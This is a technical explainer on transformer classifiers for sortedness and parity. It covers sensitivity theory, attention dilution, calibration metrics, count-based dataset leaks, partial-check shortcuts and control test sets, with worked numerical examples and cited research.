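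A score near 50% doesn't show that the network is unable to compute the rule. For parity over the whole string, Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that suitable weights exist but that training has great difficulty finding them, especially for long strings. They explain this difficulty with average sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would flip the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of length n, it is n for parity, 1 for reporting the first bit, and roughly proportional to √n for majority.

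The difficulty comes from the averaging in attention. When a head spreads its weight over n positions, changing one bit changes its output by only about 1/n, so the network has to amplify this small difference to flip its answer. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own spread and so magnifies differences when the spread is small. But such strong amplification makes the network sensitive to small changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that on long strings, even slight random changes to the weights of a network that computes parity cause many errors. The good solutions are therefore isolated, and training has to find one of them almost exactly.

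In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits became steadily more fragile as length increased on parity, but changed little on majority or on reporting the first bit. Some networks learned parity at length 25, and their fragility rose sharply just as the loss fell. When the network could write down the parity of each successive prefix, every step depended on only two bits, and fragility stayed low even at lengths of around 300. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theory is limited to very long inputs and networks without causal masking, and that it describes the solutions rather than how training reaches them.

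Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, extend this work by counting the strings on which changing any single bit leaves the answer the same. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has many such strings once the input is long enough. Parity has none, so random weights almost never compute it on long inputs. But reporting the first bit also has none, and transformers learn that task reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem therefore cannot by itself explain why a network fails on strings of 20 or 30 bits.

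Sensitivity is also a poor explanation for failure on sortedness. Only 11 of the 1,024 strings of length ten are sorted, and most unsorted strings stay unsorted after any single change. At least 923 strings have a sensitivity of zero, and the average is 180/1,024, or about 0.18, compared with 10 for parity. The theorem of Kövér and colleagues therefore gives no reason to expect difficulty. These figures are for uniformly random strings, though. A balanced training set contains far more sorted strings, which are very sensitive because changing any bit other than the last 0 or the first 1 breaks the order.

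Altabaa and colleagues compared several theories with the performance of small transformers and found that low sensitivity does not guarantee that a network will learn a task. The sensitivity theory was right about six of the nine tasks it covers. The other three had low sensitivity, but the networks failed to learn them. On parity, the networks failed to fit even their training data, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training rather than to what the architecture can express. That attribution depends on separate proofs that a transformer can compute parity, because an architecture that cannot express a rule might also fail to fit its training data.

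## What confidence near fifty percent means

A network that outputs 0.51 for every sorted list and 0.49 for every unsorted one is never more than 51% confident, yet it classifies every list correctly. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each output falls. Other metrics measure how far the outputs are from 0.5, how well they match the true frequencies, and whether sorted lists get higher outputs than unsorted ones.

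### Four classifiers on balanced data

Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. An output of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 whichever label is correct. At 95% confidence, the loss is 0.05 for a right answer and 3.00 for a wrong one. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report the loss in bits, so 0.693 becomes 1 bit.

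The Brier score is the average squared difference between the output probability and the label, which is 1 for sorted and 0 for unsorted. It cannot exceed 1, so a few very confident errors affect it less than they affect log loss.

A classifier is well calibrated if its output probabilities match actual frequencies so that, for example, 70% of the lists with an output of 0.7 are sorted. The calibration gap in the table below is the average absolute difference between an output and the share of lists with that output that are sorted.

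AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sorted list a higher output than a randomly chosen unsorted one, with ties counting as half. Changing the 0.5 threshold doesn't affect it.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.5 for every list | 50% | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident: 95% confident, wrong half the time | 50% | 1.52 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
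| Shifted: 0.49 for sorted lists, 0.48 for unsorted | 50% | 0.684 | 0.245 | 0.495 | 1 |
| Weak but correct: 0.51 for sorted lists, 0.49 for unsorted | 100% | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.49 | 1 |

The constant classifier is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the classes apart, so good calibration is not evidence of learning. Log loss is also a poor guide here. The shifted classifier and the weak but correct classifier both separate the classes perfectly, but their losses are so close to 0.693 that a training curve would look almost flat.

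### What each pattern suggests

Outputs of 0.5 on every input suggest that the network has found no usable signal. A network that ignores order behaves this way if it trains on count-matched pairs, in which two sequences have the same token counts but opposite labels. It gives both sequences the same output p, and the average loss on the pair, −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.5.

High confidence with 50% accuracy suggests a shortcut that has stopped working. Suppose the sorted lists in training rarely repeat a digit and the unsorted ones usually do. A count-only network can then learn to give any list without repeats a 0.95 probability of being sorted. On count-matched pairs without repeats, it gives 0.95 to both members and is wrong about one of them. Its average log loss is 1.52, worse than the 0.69 of a network that always outputs 0.5. Memorised training examples and shuffled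 test labels can also cause confident errors.

The shifted classifier only needs its threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.485 to reach 100% accuracy. A change in class balance often causes such shifts. Suppose one training list in 120 is sorted, and the evidence in a particular list favours "sorted" by 50 to 1. The correct odds in training are 50 to 119, which correspond to an output of 0.30, so the network classifies the list as "unsorted". On a balanced test set, the same evidence should give an output of 0.98.

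A weak but correct signal may need only a change of scale. An output of 0.51 corresponds to a score z of 0.04, and multiplying every score by 100 raises the output to 0.98 without changing any answer. Platt scaling, a standard correction, fits a multiplier and a shift to examples separate from the test set. It can bring the log loss of the shifted and the weak but correct classifiers close to zero, but it can't bring the log loss of the constant and overconfident classifiers below 0.693. Log loss is therefore more informative about a weak signal after rescaling than before.

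AUC can still be close to 0.5 when a network relies heavily on token counts and slightly on order. Suppose the sorted member of every count-matched pair has an output 0.001 higher than its partner, but outputs differ much more than that from pair to pair. With 500 pairs, the AUC is 0.501. Comparing the outputs within each pair reveals the effect, because the sorted member has the higher output in all 500. Differences of around one part in ten million aren't evidence that the network uses order, since rounding can produce them when the same numbers are added in a different order.

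### How little one token can change

Weak but correct outputs also have a theoretical explanation. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one token of an n-token input, other than the last, changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. The constant depends on the network's weights and number of layers.

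The proof uses softmax, the function that converts attention scores to weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. If all scores lie between −A and A, no token can receive a weight above

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)).

With 1,000 tokens and A = 1, this maximum is 0.7%. Changing one token therefore has little effect on the other positions in the first layer, and by induction the effect stays of order 1/n through any fixed number of layers. The output probability varies smoothly with the final vector, so it also changes by at most order 1/n.

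Changing any single bit of a string flips its parity. A network that classifies every string correctly must therefore put each string and its neighbours on opposite sides of 0.5, even though their outputs differ by only about 1/n. So as the strings get longer, all the network's outputs approach 0.5 and its log loss approaches 1 bit.

For sortedness, the limit on confidence applies to fewer strings. Sorted bit strings are also sensitive to single changes, so a correct network covered by the theorem has to give outputs near 0.5 for long sorted strings and the hard negatives next to them. A random unsorted string usually differs from every sorted one in many positions, so its output can be far from 0.5. A network with a correct rule can therefore have low confidence on sorted lists and hard negatives but high confidence on random shuffles.

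Hahn notes that the result is asymptotic, so a transformer can be both accurate and confident up to any fixed length. The constant can be very large. With A = 5 instead of 1, a single token among 1,000 can receive 96% of the weight, and the maximum falls to 2% only at a million tokens. The proof also requires position vectors of bounded size. It doesn't cover the two-head sortedness network described earlier, whose attention scores grow with n², so that network's heads stay sharp at every length. The theorem limits log loss, not accuracy. Hahn explains that proving a comparable limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

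### A parity network that is always right

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy for strings of any length, though its confidence approaches fifty percent as the strings get longer. A classification token occupies position 0, and n is the number of positions including that one.

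1. A head in the first layer gives every position equal weight. It computes k/n, where k is the number of 1s.
2. The feed-forward network compares k/n with the position i/n, which comes from the positional encoding. It writes the value 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Each averages the values from step 2, and the network subtracts the second average from the first. The result is positive when k is odd.

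For 110, n is 4 and k is 2, so the network writes 0.25 at position 2. With a moderate preference in each head (c = 1 in the formula below), the odd-favouring head gives that position a weight of 0.06 and the even-favouring head gives it 0.44. The score is 0.25 × 0.06 − 0.25 × 0.44 = −0.095 and the output is 0.476, so the network correctly classifies the number of 1s as even.

When n is even, the score is 2·tanh(c)/n² for an odd number of 1s and the negative of this for an even number, where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. Because tanh(c) is always below 1, the score stays below 2/n² however large c is. Chiang and Cholak's implementation correctly classified every string they tested, at lengths up to 1,000, while its log loss approached 1 bit.

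Their remedy is layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its standard deviation. An added layer reduces the final vector to s, −s and zeros, where s is the score. In the simplest case, with no zeros, the standard deviation is the absolute value of s, so normalisation turns s into 1 or −1 however small it was. A large output weight can then make the network as confident as desired.

In practice, programs add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The vector's two entries then become s/√(s² + ε) and its negative, so normalisation can magnify s by at most 1/√ε. This limit is 316 for ε = 0.00001, the value Chiang and Cholak used in their training experiments. The table applies this normalisation to the scores for c = 1.

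| Positions n | Size of score | Output for an odd count | Log loss (bits) | Score after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.524 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.504 | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.50004 | 0.9999 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.5000004 | 0.999999 | 0.0005 |

In the experiments, normalisation in every layer with a positive ε lowered the log loss, but the loss still rose towards 1 bit as sequences got longer. With ε = 0, the loss did not depend on length.

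However, all their attempts to train a transformer on parity failed. The construction also relies on a positional encoding, i/n, that depends on input length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer construction that needs neither a length-dependent encoding nor layer normalisation.

### When attention spreads out

The same dilution can reduce accuracy as well as confidence. Chiang and Cholak illustrate this with the task of reporting the first bit. In a simple one-layer network whose head favours the first position by an amount c, the score has the same sign as

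±(e^c − 1)/2 + (k − n/2),

with a plus if the first bit is 1 and a minus if it is 0. The second term depends only on the token counts. With c = 3, the first term is ±9.5 and the network is right on every string of up to 20 bits. In random strings of about 1,000 bits, the second term is typically around 16 in size, and accuracy falls to about 74%. A network that correctly uses position on short inputs can thus drift towards a count-only rule on long ones. The transformers they trained on short strings had similar trouble. After training at length 10, accuracy at length 1,000 was hardly better than chance.

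Multiplying the attention scores by log n solved the problem at every training length in the experiments. It also slightly improved machine translation when the test sentences were longer than those in training.

More recent work confirms that spreading is a general problem. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items. They trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. When they sharpened the weights by an amount that depended on how spread out the weights were, the last two figures rose only to 57.7% and 14.0%. In Gemma 2B, a small language model, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores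 averaged 5.69 on an input of about 4,000 tokens. A head with that gap can give no token more than about 7% of its weight, although a head with the widest gap, 14.78, can give one token nearly all of it.

Researchers disagree about how much sharpening long inputs need. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives a factor of log n for an input of n tokens in a simplified model. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest. If every other token scores one unit below the top token, multiplying the scores by log n keeps about half the weight on the top token at any length. If the gap narrows as the input grows, the factor has to grow faster than log n. For a Qwen model reading beyond its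 training length, the best factor grew roughly as (log n)² or slightly faster, while a small GPT model trained from scratch learned one that grew more like √(log n). *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also attributes the competing formulas to differences in the scores.

Other designs can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that such attention need not spread out. But sharper attention helps only when the right token has the highest score. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) separates spreading from scoring errors, since putting all the weight on the top score removes the spreading but does not correct the scores.

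If accuracy doesn't fall, lower confidence on longer lists is therefore weak evidence that the network hasn't learned a correct rule. If accuracy falls too, the network may be failing to pick out the relevant tokens from the others.

### Confidence during training

Tracking a model's confidence on each example during training can help explain a low final value. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability a language model gave to each example's true label after every pass through the training data. For each example, they plotted the average of these probabilities against their standard deviation. They call the average "confidence", but it can fall below 0.5 because it is based on the probability of the true label, which may not be the label the model chose.

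A network's confidence in the true label can average 0.5 for more than one reason. If the confidence is 0.5 after each of ten training passes, its standard deviation is 0. If it is 0.05 after each of the first five passes and 0.95 after each of the next five, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the network has learned the example.

Examples whose average and standard deviation are both low often have wrong labels. To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a collection of commonsense questions, and the averages for those examples fell. They then used the averages to flag suspicious examples in the original data and rechecked a sample by hand. Of the flagged examples, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others.

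A low average probability for the true label can come from a bad label, an ambiguous example, or a rule the network has not learned, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which. In the sortedness task, the first two causes are easy to rule out because a program can check every label and no list is ambiguous. If a network compares only the first and last numbers, the hard negative 2 7 5 9 has a low true-label probability throughout training, just as a mislabelled list would.

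Difficult examples can also prevent learning. A model trained on the third of WinoGrande with the highest standard deviations scored 87.6% on a separate test set, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all the data. With only the top 17%, the model stayed at chance level until the researchers replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones. A sortedness network trained only on hard negatives and sorted lists might fail for the same reason.

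### What to plot

Separate histograms of output probability for sorted and unsorted lists distinguish the four constructed classifiers. The constant classifier has both classes in a single spike at 0.5. The overconfident one has spikes at 0.05 and 0.95, each containing the same share of sorted lists as of unsorted lists. For the other two, the classes form separate spikes only 0.01 or 0.02 apart, so the axis has to be narrow enough to show the gap. For very weak signals it is better to plot the score z, because the probabilities can be too close to 0.5 to tell apart. At 10,000 positions, the parity network's outputs differ from 0.5 by about four parts in a billion, and ordinary 32-bit numbers round them to exactly 0.5. Histograms for each length show whether confidence falls as lists get longer, and histograms for hard negatives show whether it is low only near the boundary between the classes.

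A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping the test lists into bins by output probability and plotting the share of sorted lists in each bin against the bin's average output. A well-calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The overconfident classifier has points at 0.05 and 0.95, both at a height of 50%, while the weak but correct one has points at 0.49 and 0.51, at heights of 0% and 100%. But the usual bins of width 0.1 can hide a signal. Both outputs of the shifted classifier, 0.48 and 0.49, fall into the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, where the average output is 0.485 and half the lists are sorted. The single point lies almost on the diagonal, so the classifier looks like one that has learned nothing. Bins that each hold the same number of lists separate the two outputs.

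## How counts and partial checks come to predict the label

Because experimenters have to construct sorted lists, the two classes often have different token counts, and a network can then score well above 50% without using order. Even when the counts match, a network can score above 99% on random unsorted lists by comparing just a few positions.

### The best score from counts alone

For each possible set of token counts, the most accurate count-only rule picks the class in which those counts are more common. With two equally common classes, its accuracy is

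½ × Σ max(P(c | sorted), P(c | unsorted)),

where the sum runs over all possible sets of counts c, P(c | sorted) is the share of sorted lists with counts c, and P(c | unsorted) is the same share for unsorted lists. No count-only rule can do better, so this number is the count-only ceiling. It is 50% when the counts have the same distribution in both classes and 100% when no set of counts occurs in both.

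In the bit-string task of van Doornmalen and colleagues, the number of 1s determines the token counts for strings of a fixed length. Suppose the strings have four bits, and the generator draws sorted examples uniformly from the five sorted strings and unsorted examples uniformly from the other eleven.

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sorted strings | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
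| Share of unsorted strings | 0 | 3/11 | 5/11 | 3/11 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | 0.200 | 0.273 | 0.455 | 0.273 | 0.200 |

The bottom row adds up to 1.4, so the ceiling is 70%. The rule that reaches it labels 0000 and 1111 "sorted" and everything else "unsorted". It is right for two of the five sorted strings and all the unsorted ones.

With the same procedure, the ceiling stays near 70% up to about eight bits and then rises.

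| Length | Best rule answers "unsorted" when the number of 1s is | Sorted strings right | Unsorted strings right | Count-only ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 10 | 3 to 7 | 55% | 90% | 72% |
| 20 | 7 to 13 | 67% | 88% | 78% |
| 100 | 40 to 60 | 79% | 96% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 460 to 540 | 92% | 99% | 95% |

If sorted strings are drawn uniformly, every number of 1s is equally likely. The bits of unsorted strings behave like coin tosses, so about half are 1s, and the typical deviation from half grows only with the square root of the length. As strings get longer, a smaller share of the sorted ones has a number of 1s in the range that contains nearly all the unsorted ones.

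A network that used only counts could therefore score 70% on four bits, 78% on twenty and 88% on a hundred, and someone plotting accuracy against length might mistake the rise for improvement at judging order. Accuracy reliably above the ceiling for counts alone proves that a network uses order, and on this 20-bit data that ceiling is 78% rather than 50%.

The leak comes from the sampling procedure, not the task. If the generator makes its sorted strings by sorting random ones, the ceiling falls to 56% for four-bit strings and to within a thousandth of a percentage point of 50% for twenty-bit strings.

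Even very small networks can compute the token counts a classifier would need. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers without positional encodings to report how often each token occurs in a sequence of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. Several designs learned to do this perfectly. Some compared tokens with one another in the attention layer, a method that in theory needs only one hidden unit in the feed-forward network. Others stored the whole alphabet in the feed-forward network, which takes at least one hidden unit per possible token. However, these networks were trained on the correct counts, while a classifier has to learn from the labels alone that counts are useful.

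### Where count leaks come from

A generator can easily leak the label through repeated values by accident. Suppose it makes sorted lists by picking four different digits and arranging them in order, and makes unsorted lists by drawing four digits independently. About 48% of the unsorted lists then contain a repeat and none of the sorted ones do, so answering "unsorted" whenever a digit repeats scores 74%. With eight digits, this rule scores 99%. If the generator instead draws its sorted lists evenly from all 715 sorted lists of four digits, 71% of them contain a repeat, more than in the unsorted class. The opposite rule, answering "sorted" whenever a digit repeats, then scores 61%. A network that learned the repeat rule from one of these datasets would do worse than chance on the other.

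Sorted and unsorted lists can also differ in their range of values. One way to make a sorted list is to start with a random digit and add another random digit to get each next number. Lists of ten numbers made this way rarely go above 70. If the unsorted lists contain ten random numbers from 0 to 99, about 97% of them include a number above 70, so a classifier that checks only for such a number scores about 98%.

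Length is also a count-only feature, because it is the sum of the token counts. It can predict the label even when both classes come from the same generator. Suppose an experimenter makes random orderings of two to six different numbers, with each length equally common, labels them correctly and then balances the classes. Half of all two-number lists are sorted, compared with one in 720 six-number lists, so the sorted class consists mostly of short lists. A classifier that answers "sorted" for lists of two or three numbers and "unsorted" for longer ones is 81% accurate.

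Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, measured how strongly a language model can depend on length. They had encountered the problem in insurance work, where files on catastrophic claims differ in length from files on ordinary ones. They trained RoBERTa to tell negative Yelp reviews from positive ones, keeping only negative reviews of more than 127 tokens and positive reviews of fewer than 127.

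| Overlap in length between classes in training | All test reviews | Test reviews with the training pattern | Test reviews with the pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

The top row shows that RoBERTa could learn to judge the reviews by their content. When length separated the classes perfectly, the model seems to have ignored the content entirely. Performance still dropped a lot when the classes partly overlapped in length, but the usual kind of test, with the same length pattern as the training data, showed none of these failures. Each figure comes from a single training run, though three other models gave nearly the same results when there was no overlap.

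Padding can also reveal length. Programs often pad short lists with a special token so that they can process many lists at once. The number of padding tokens depends on the list's length, and the network can use this number if its attention layers don't exclude those tokens. This matters most for a network that uses full attention, averages over positions and has no positional encodings. Such a network responds only to the proportions of tokens, so without padding it gives 2 5 and 2 2 5 5 the same answer. Padding changes the proportions, which lets the network distinguish the two lists.

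### A test for single tokens

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical test for tokens that predict the label too well. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. Even "amazing" in a film review should not, because a competent reader knows that it can appear in a negative one. If a token occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a given label, the test computes

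z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected if the token carries no information, which is 1/2 for two balanced classes.

Suppose 1,000 lists contain a 9 and 556 of them are sorted. Then z = (0.556 − 0.5)/√(0.25/1,000) = 3.54. Testing many tokens produces some high z values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divide their significance level of 0.01 by the number of tokens. For ten digits, the threshold for z is about 3.09, so the 9 is flagged as suspicious. For a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the threshold would be about 4.96, and the same result would not be flagged.

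More data from the same source makes such a bias easier to detect but does not remove it. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as rejection, in which a person or program discards a share r of the examples that combine a token with one of the labels. A remaining example that contains the token then has the other label with probability 1/(2 − r). If one in five unsorted lists containing a 9 is discarded, a remaining list with a 9 is sorted with probability 1/1.8, or 55.6%, however many lists the generator makes. With 10,000 of these remaining lists instead of 1,000, z rises from about 3.5 to about 11.

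Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with three labels, and found far more suspicious words than earlier methods had. *No More Distractions* (2024) reports that "nobody" appears with the contradiction label 99% of the time in SNLI. But the test also flags common words with much weaker biases, such as "for" and "to". To see whether these biases affect models, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words as input. The model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. A single word is an unnatural input, as they acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

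The test is most useful during data generation. *Jamp* (2023), which introduced a Japanese dataset about reasoning with time, used it at that stage and changed words and sentence templates until few correlations remained. Selecting examples afterwards can also help. Swayamdipta and colleagues' method, described earlier, keeps the examples on which a model's confidence varied most during training. In SNLI, this left far fewer suspicious words than a random selection of the same size.

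A dataset can pass the test and still leak the label through counts. In the 20-bit data above, sorted and unsorted strings both contain ten 1s on average, so exactly half of all the 1s occur in sorted strings and z is close to zero. But a classifier that only counts the 1s scores 78%, because the counts vary more widely in one class than in the other. Gardner and colleagues also count every appearance of a word separately. This overstates the evidence in lists with many repeats, because all the tokens in one list share a label.

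### Checking only some positions

Matching the counts removes these leaks but not shortcuts that use a little order. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted both kinds in collections of film reviews and online comments. In one version, a single added token indicated the label. In another, two added tokens appeared together and their order indicated the label, so counting tokens didn't help. BERT and the LSTM, an older kind of network, learned every planted shortcut, with at least 99.7% accuracy on test examples that contained it, while models trained on the original data scored 50% on those examples. Planting the shortcuts lowered average accuracy on the ordinary test sets by at most 0.6 points, so those tests would hardly have revealed them.

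In the sortedness task, the unsorted examples are usually random orderings of different numbers. A partial check passes every sorted list, so it is wrong only on random orderings that happen to pass. Comparing any single pair of numbers scores 75%, just as comparing the first and last numbers did earlier.

If the network checks k separate pairs of neighbours, such as positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, the results are independent, so a random ordering passes all of them with probability 2^(−k) and the accuracy is 1 − 2^(−(k+1)). If it instead checks that m consecutive numbers are in order, only one of their m! arrangements passes, and the accuracy is 1 − 1/(2·m!).

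| Partial check | Random orderings that pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 in 2 | 75% |
| Two separate pairs | 1 in 4 | 87.5% |
| Four separate pairs | 1 in 16 | 96.9% |
| Three consecutive numbers | 1 in 6 | 91.7% |
| Five consecutive numbers | 1 in 120 | 99.6% |

Checking four separate pairs and checking five consecutive numbers both take four comparisons, but a randomly ordered list is much less likely to pass the second check. Once two numbers are in ascending order, the next is larger than both only a third of the time. The one after that has to be the largest of four, and so on, so the probability of passing is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 1/120, compared with 1/16 for the separate pairs.

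A network that checks only five consecutive numbers has an accuracy of 99.6%, which is hard to distinguish from a perfect score. On 200 balanced test lists, it has a 43% chance of making no mistakes. It would do much worse on hard negatives. If one random pair of neighbours is swapped in a list of ten numbers, a network that checks the first five catches the swap only four times in nine.

### Spot-checking a list

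Computer scientists have studied partial checks for another purpose in property testing, where a tester reads a small part of its input and must distinguish inputs that have some property from those that are far from having it. In *Spot-Checkers* (1999), Ergün, Kannan and colleagues used this idea to check the output of a sorting program without reading all of it. Their checker must accept a correct output and, with probability at least 3/4, reject one that is far from sorted. One measure of distance is the share of entries that would have to be deleted to leave a sorted list.

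Two obvious checks for whether a list is sorted, comparing a random pair of neighbours and comparing a random pair at any distance, fail badly on certain lists. The neighbour check fails on lists like 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, where only one neighbouring pair is out of order (Raskhodnikova 2025, *Sublinear Algorithms*). The any-distance check fails on lists like 2 1 4 3 6 5 …, where only neighbouring pairs are out of order (Rubinfeld and Tam 2024, *Sublinear Time Algorithms*). In a 100-entry version of either list, half the entries must be deleted to leave a sorted list.

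| Chance that one comparison finds disorder | Fifty 1s, then fifty 0s | 2 1 4 3 … 100 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| Random pair at any distance | 50.5% | 1.0% |

The neighbour check would need to examine 75 of the 99 pairs to have a 3/4 probability of finding the single break in the list of 1s and 0s. Ergün and colleagues therefore stress that the choice of pairs is crucial. Their first method picks random positions and compares each with others at many distances, in windows that double in size.

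Their second method uses binary search, the usual way to find a number in a sorted list.

1. Pick a random position and read the number there.
2. Search for that number as if the list were sorted. Start in the middle, go left if the number is smaller than the middle entry and right if it is larger, and repeat in the remaining half.
3. Reject the list if the search does not end at the original position.

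In 2 1 4 3 6 5 7, for example, a search for the 4 starts at the 3 in the middle and goes right, although the 4 is on the left. The method relies on the fact that all the numbers whose searches succeed are in ascending order. If two searches succeed, they part at some entry that is larger than the number on its left and smaller than the number on its right, so those two numbers are in order as well. Deleting the numbers whose searches fail therefore leaves a sorted list. If sorting a list means deleting at least half of it, at least half of the searches must fail, and two searches are enough to reject it with a probability of 3/4. For 100 entries, this takes at most 14 steps. (Repeated numbers need a tie-break by position.)

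The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and Rubinfeld and Tam note that no tester can do fundamentally better. But the guarantee covers only lists that are far from sorted. A random ordering of 100 numbers is very far from sorted, since you usually have to delete more than 80 of them to leave the rest in ascending order. A list with one swapped pair needs just one deletion, and a tester this fast will usually accept it.

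A property tester also chooses new random positions for every list. A trained network has fixed weights and may check the same few positions every time, so it can fail completely on lists that are out of order only at other positions, even if it did well on random orderings.

### Why simple statistics come first

Leaks matter more if a network learns them before it learns the intended rule. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed that networks learn simple statistics first, a tendency known as the distributional simplicity bias. A network starts with averages, then learns how pairs of inputs vary together, and later learns more complicated relationships.

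Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, explain this by expanding the average loss around the average input μ. For a single input x, the expansion is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)·E[(x − μ)²]/2! + L‴(μ)·E[(x − μ)³]/3! + …

Each term combines a statistic of the data with a derivative of the network's loss. At the start of training, the factorials make the later terms small, so the loss depends mainly on simple statistics. Training then changes the derivatives, and the terms become important roughly in order. Belrose and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proof, because it assumes the higher derivatives are well behaved at the start.

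For text, they show that these statistics correspond to the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, using two kinds of artificial text. One matched only the frequencies of single tokens in the training data, and the other also matched the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. The models' loss on both kinds reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, always earlier for the single-token text. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, as the models came to rely on more complex patterns. Later it fell again, probably because the models had learned to estimate a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

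Experiments on images give more direct evidence about classifiers. Belrose and colleagues altered pictures of one class so that their averages and pairwise statistics matched those of a second class. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned over 40% of the altered pictures to the second class, compared with 10% for random guessing. Fully trained networks made this mistake much less often.

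Later work mostly supports the existence of this bias in language models. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) found that transformers trained on Wikipedia text first learned interactions among a few tokens, then among progressively more. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training, cites two further results from 2025. Chang and Bergen found that early in training, language models develop a part that predicts each token from the one before it. Michaelov and colleagues found that predictions follow overall token frequencies even earlier.

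*Position* also raises the objection that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that in natural data these may happen to be the simple ones. The best test would be to change the training data, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers rarely do this at realistic scale because of the cost. It costs little on artificial tasks, where an experimenter can make a simple pattern rare and a complicated one common.

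Even if the bias holds for sortedness, a network won't necessarily learn counts before order. In Belrose and colleagues' analysis, the simplest statistics of a sequence record how often each token occurs at each position. In the 20-bit data, the last bit is 1 in 95% of sorted strings and half of unsorted ones, and the first bit is 0 at the same rates. Answering "sorted" when the first bit is 0 and the last is 1 scores 83%, which is above the count-only ceiling. The average number of 1s is the same in both classes, so the count leak appears only in statistics of pairs. A network with positional encodings should therefore find the partial check on the first and last bits before it finds the count. The value-range leak changes how often single tokens occur, so a network could pick it up at the earliest stage.

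A simple statistic can even give a perfect score. If every list is an ordering of the numbers 1 to 10, a network can multiply each number by its position and add up the results. The sum is 385 for the sorted list and at most 384 for any other, so a threshold between the two classifies every ordering correctly, including the hard negatives. But the descending list from 20 to 11 has a sum of 770, so the same rule would misclassify it as sorted.

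## Controls that separate order from frequency

A control is a test set, an altered input or a second classifier on which the candidate rules give different results. Most controls below change the order of the tokens but keep their counts fixed, so the output of a count-only rule stays the same. Unless stated otherwise, half the test lists are sorted and no number repeats within a list.

### Count-matched pairs

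The most direct control is a test set of count-matched pairs, such as each sorted list paired with a random unsorted arrangement of the same numbers. On this set, any rule that uses only counts scores 50%, a rule that compares the first number with the last scores 75%, and a rule that checks the full order scores 100%.

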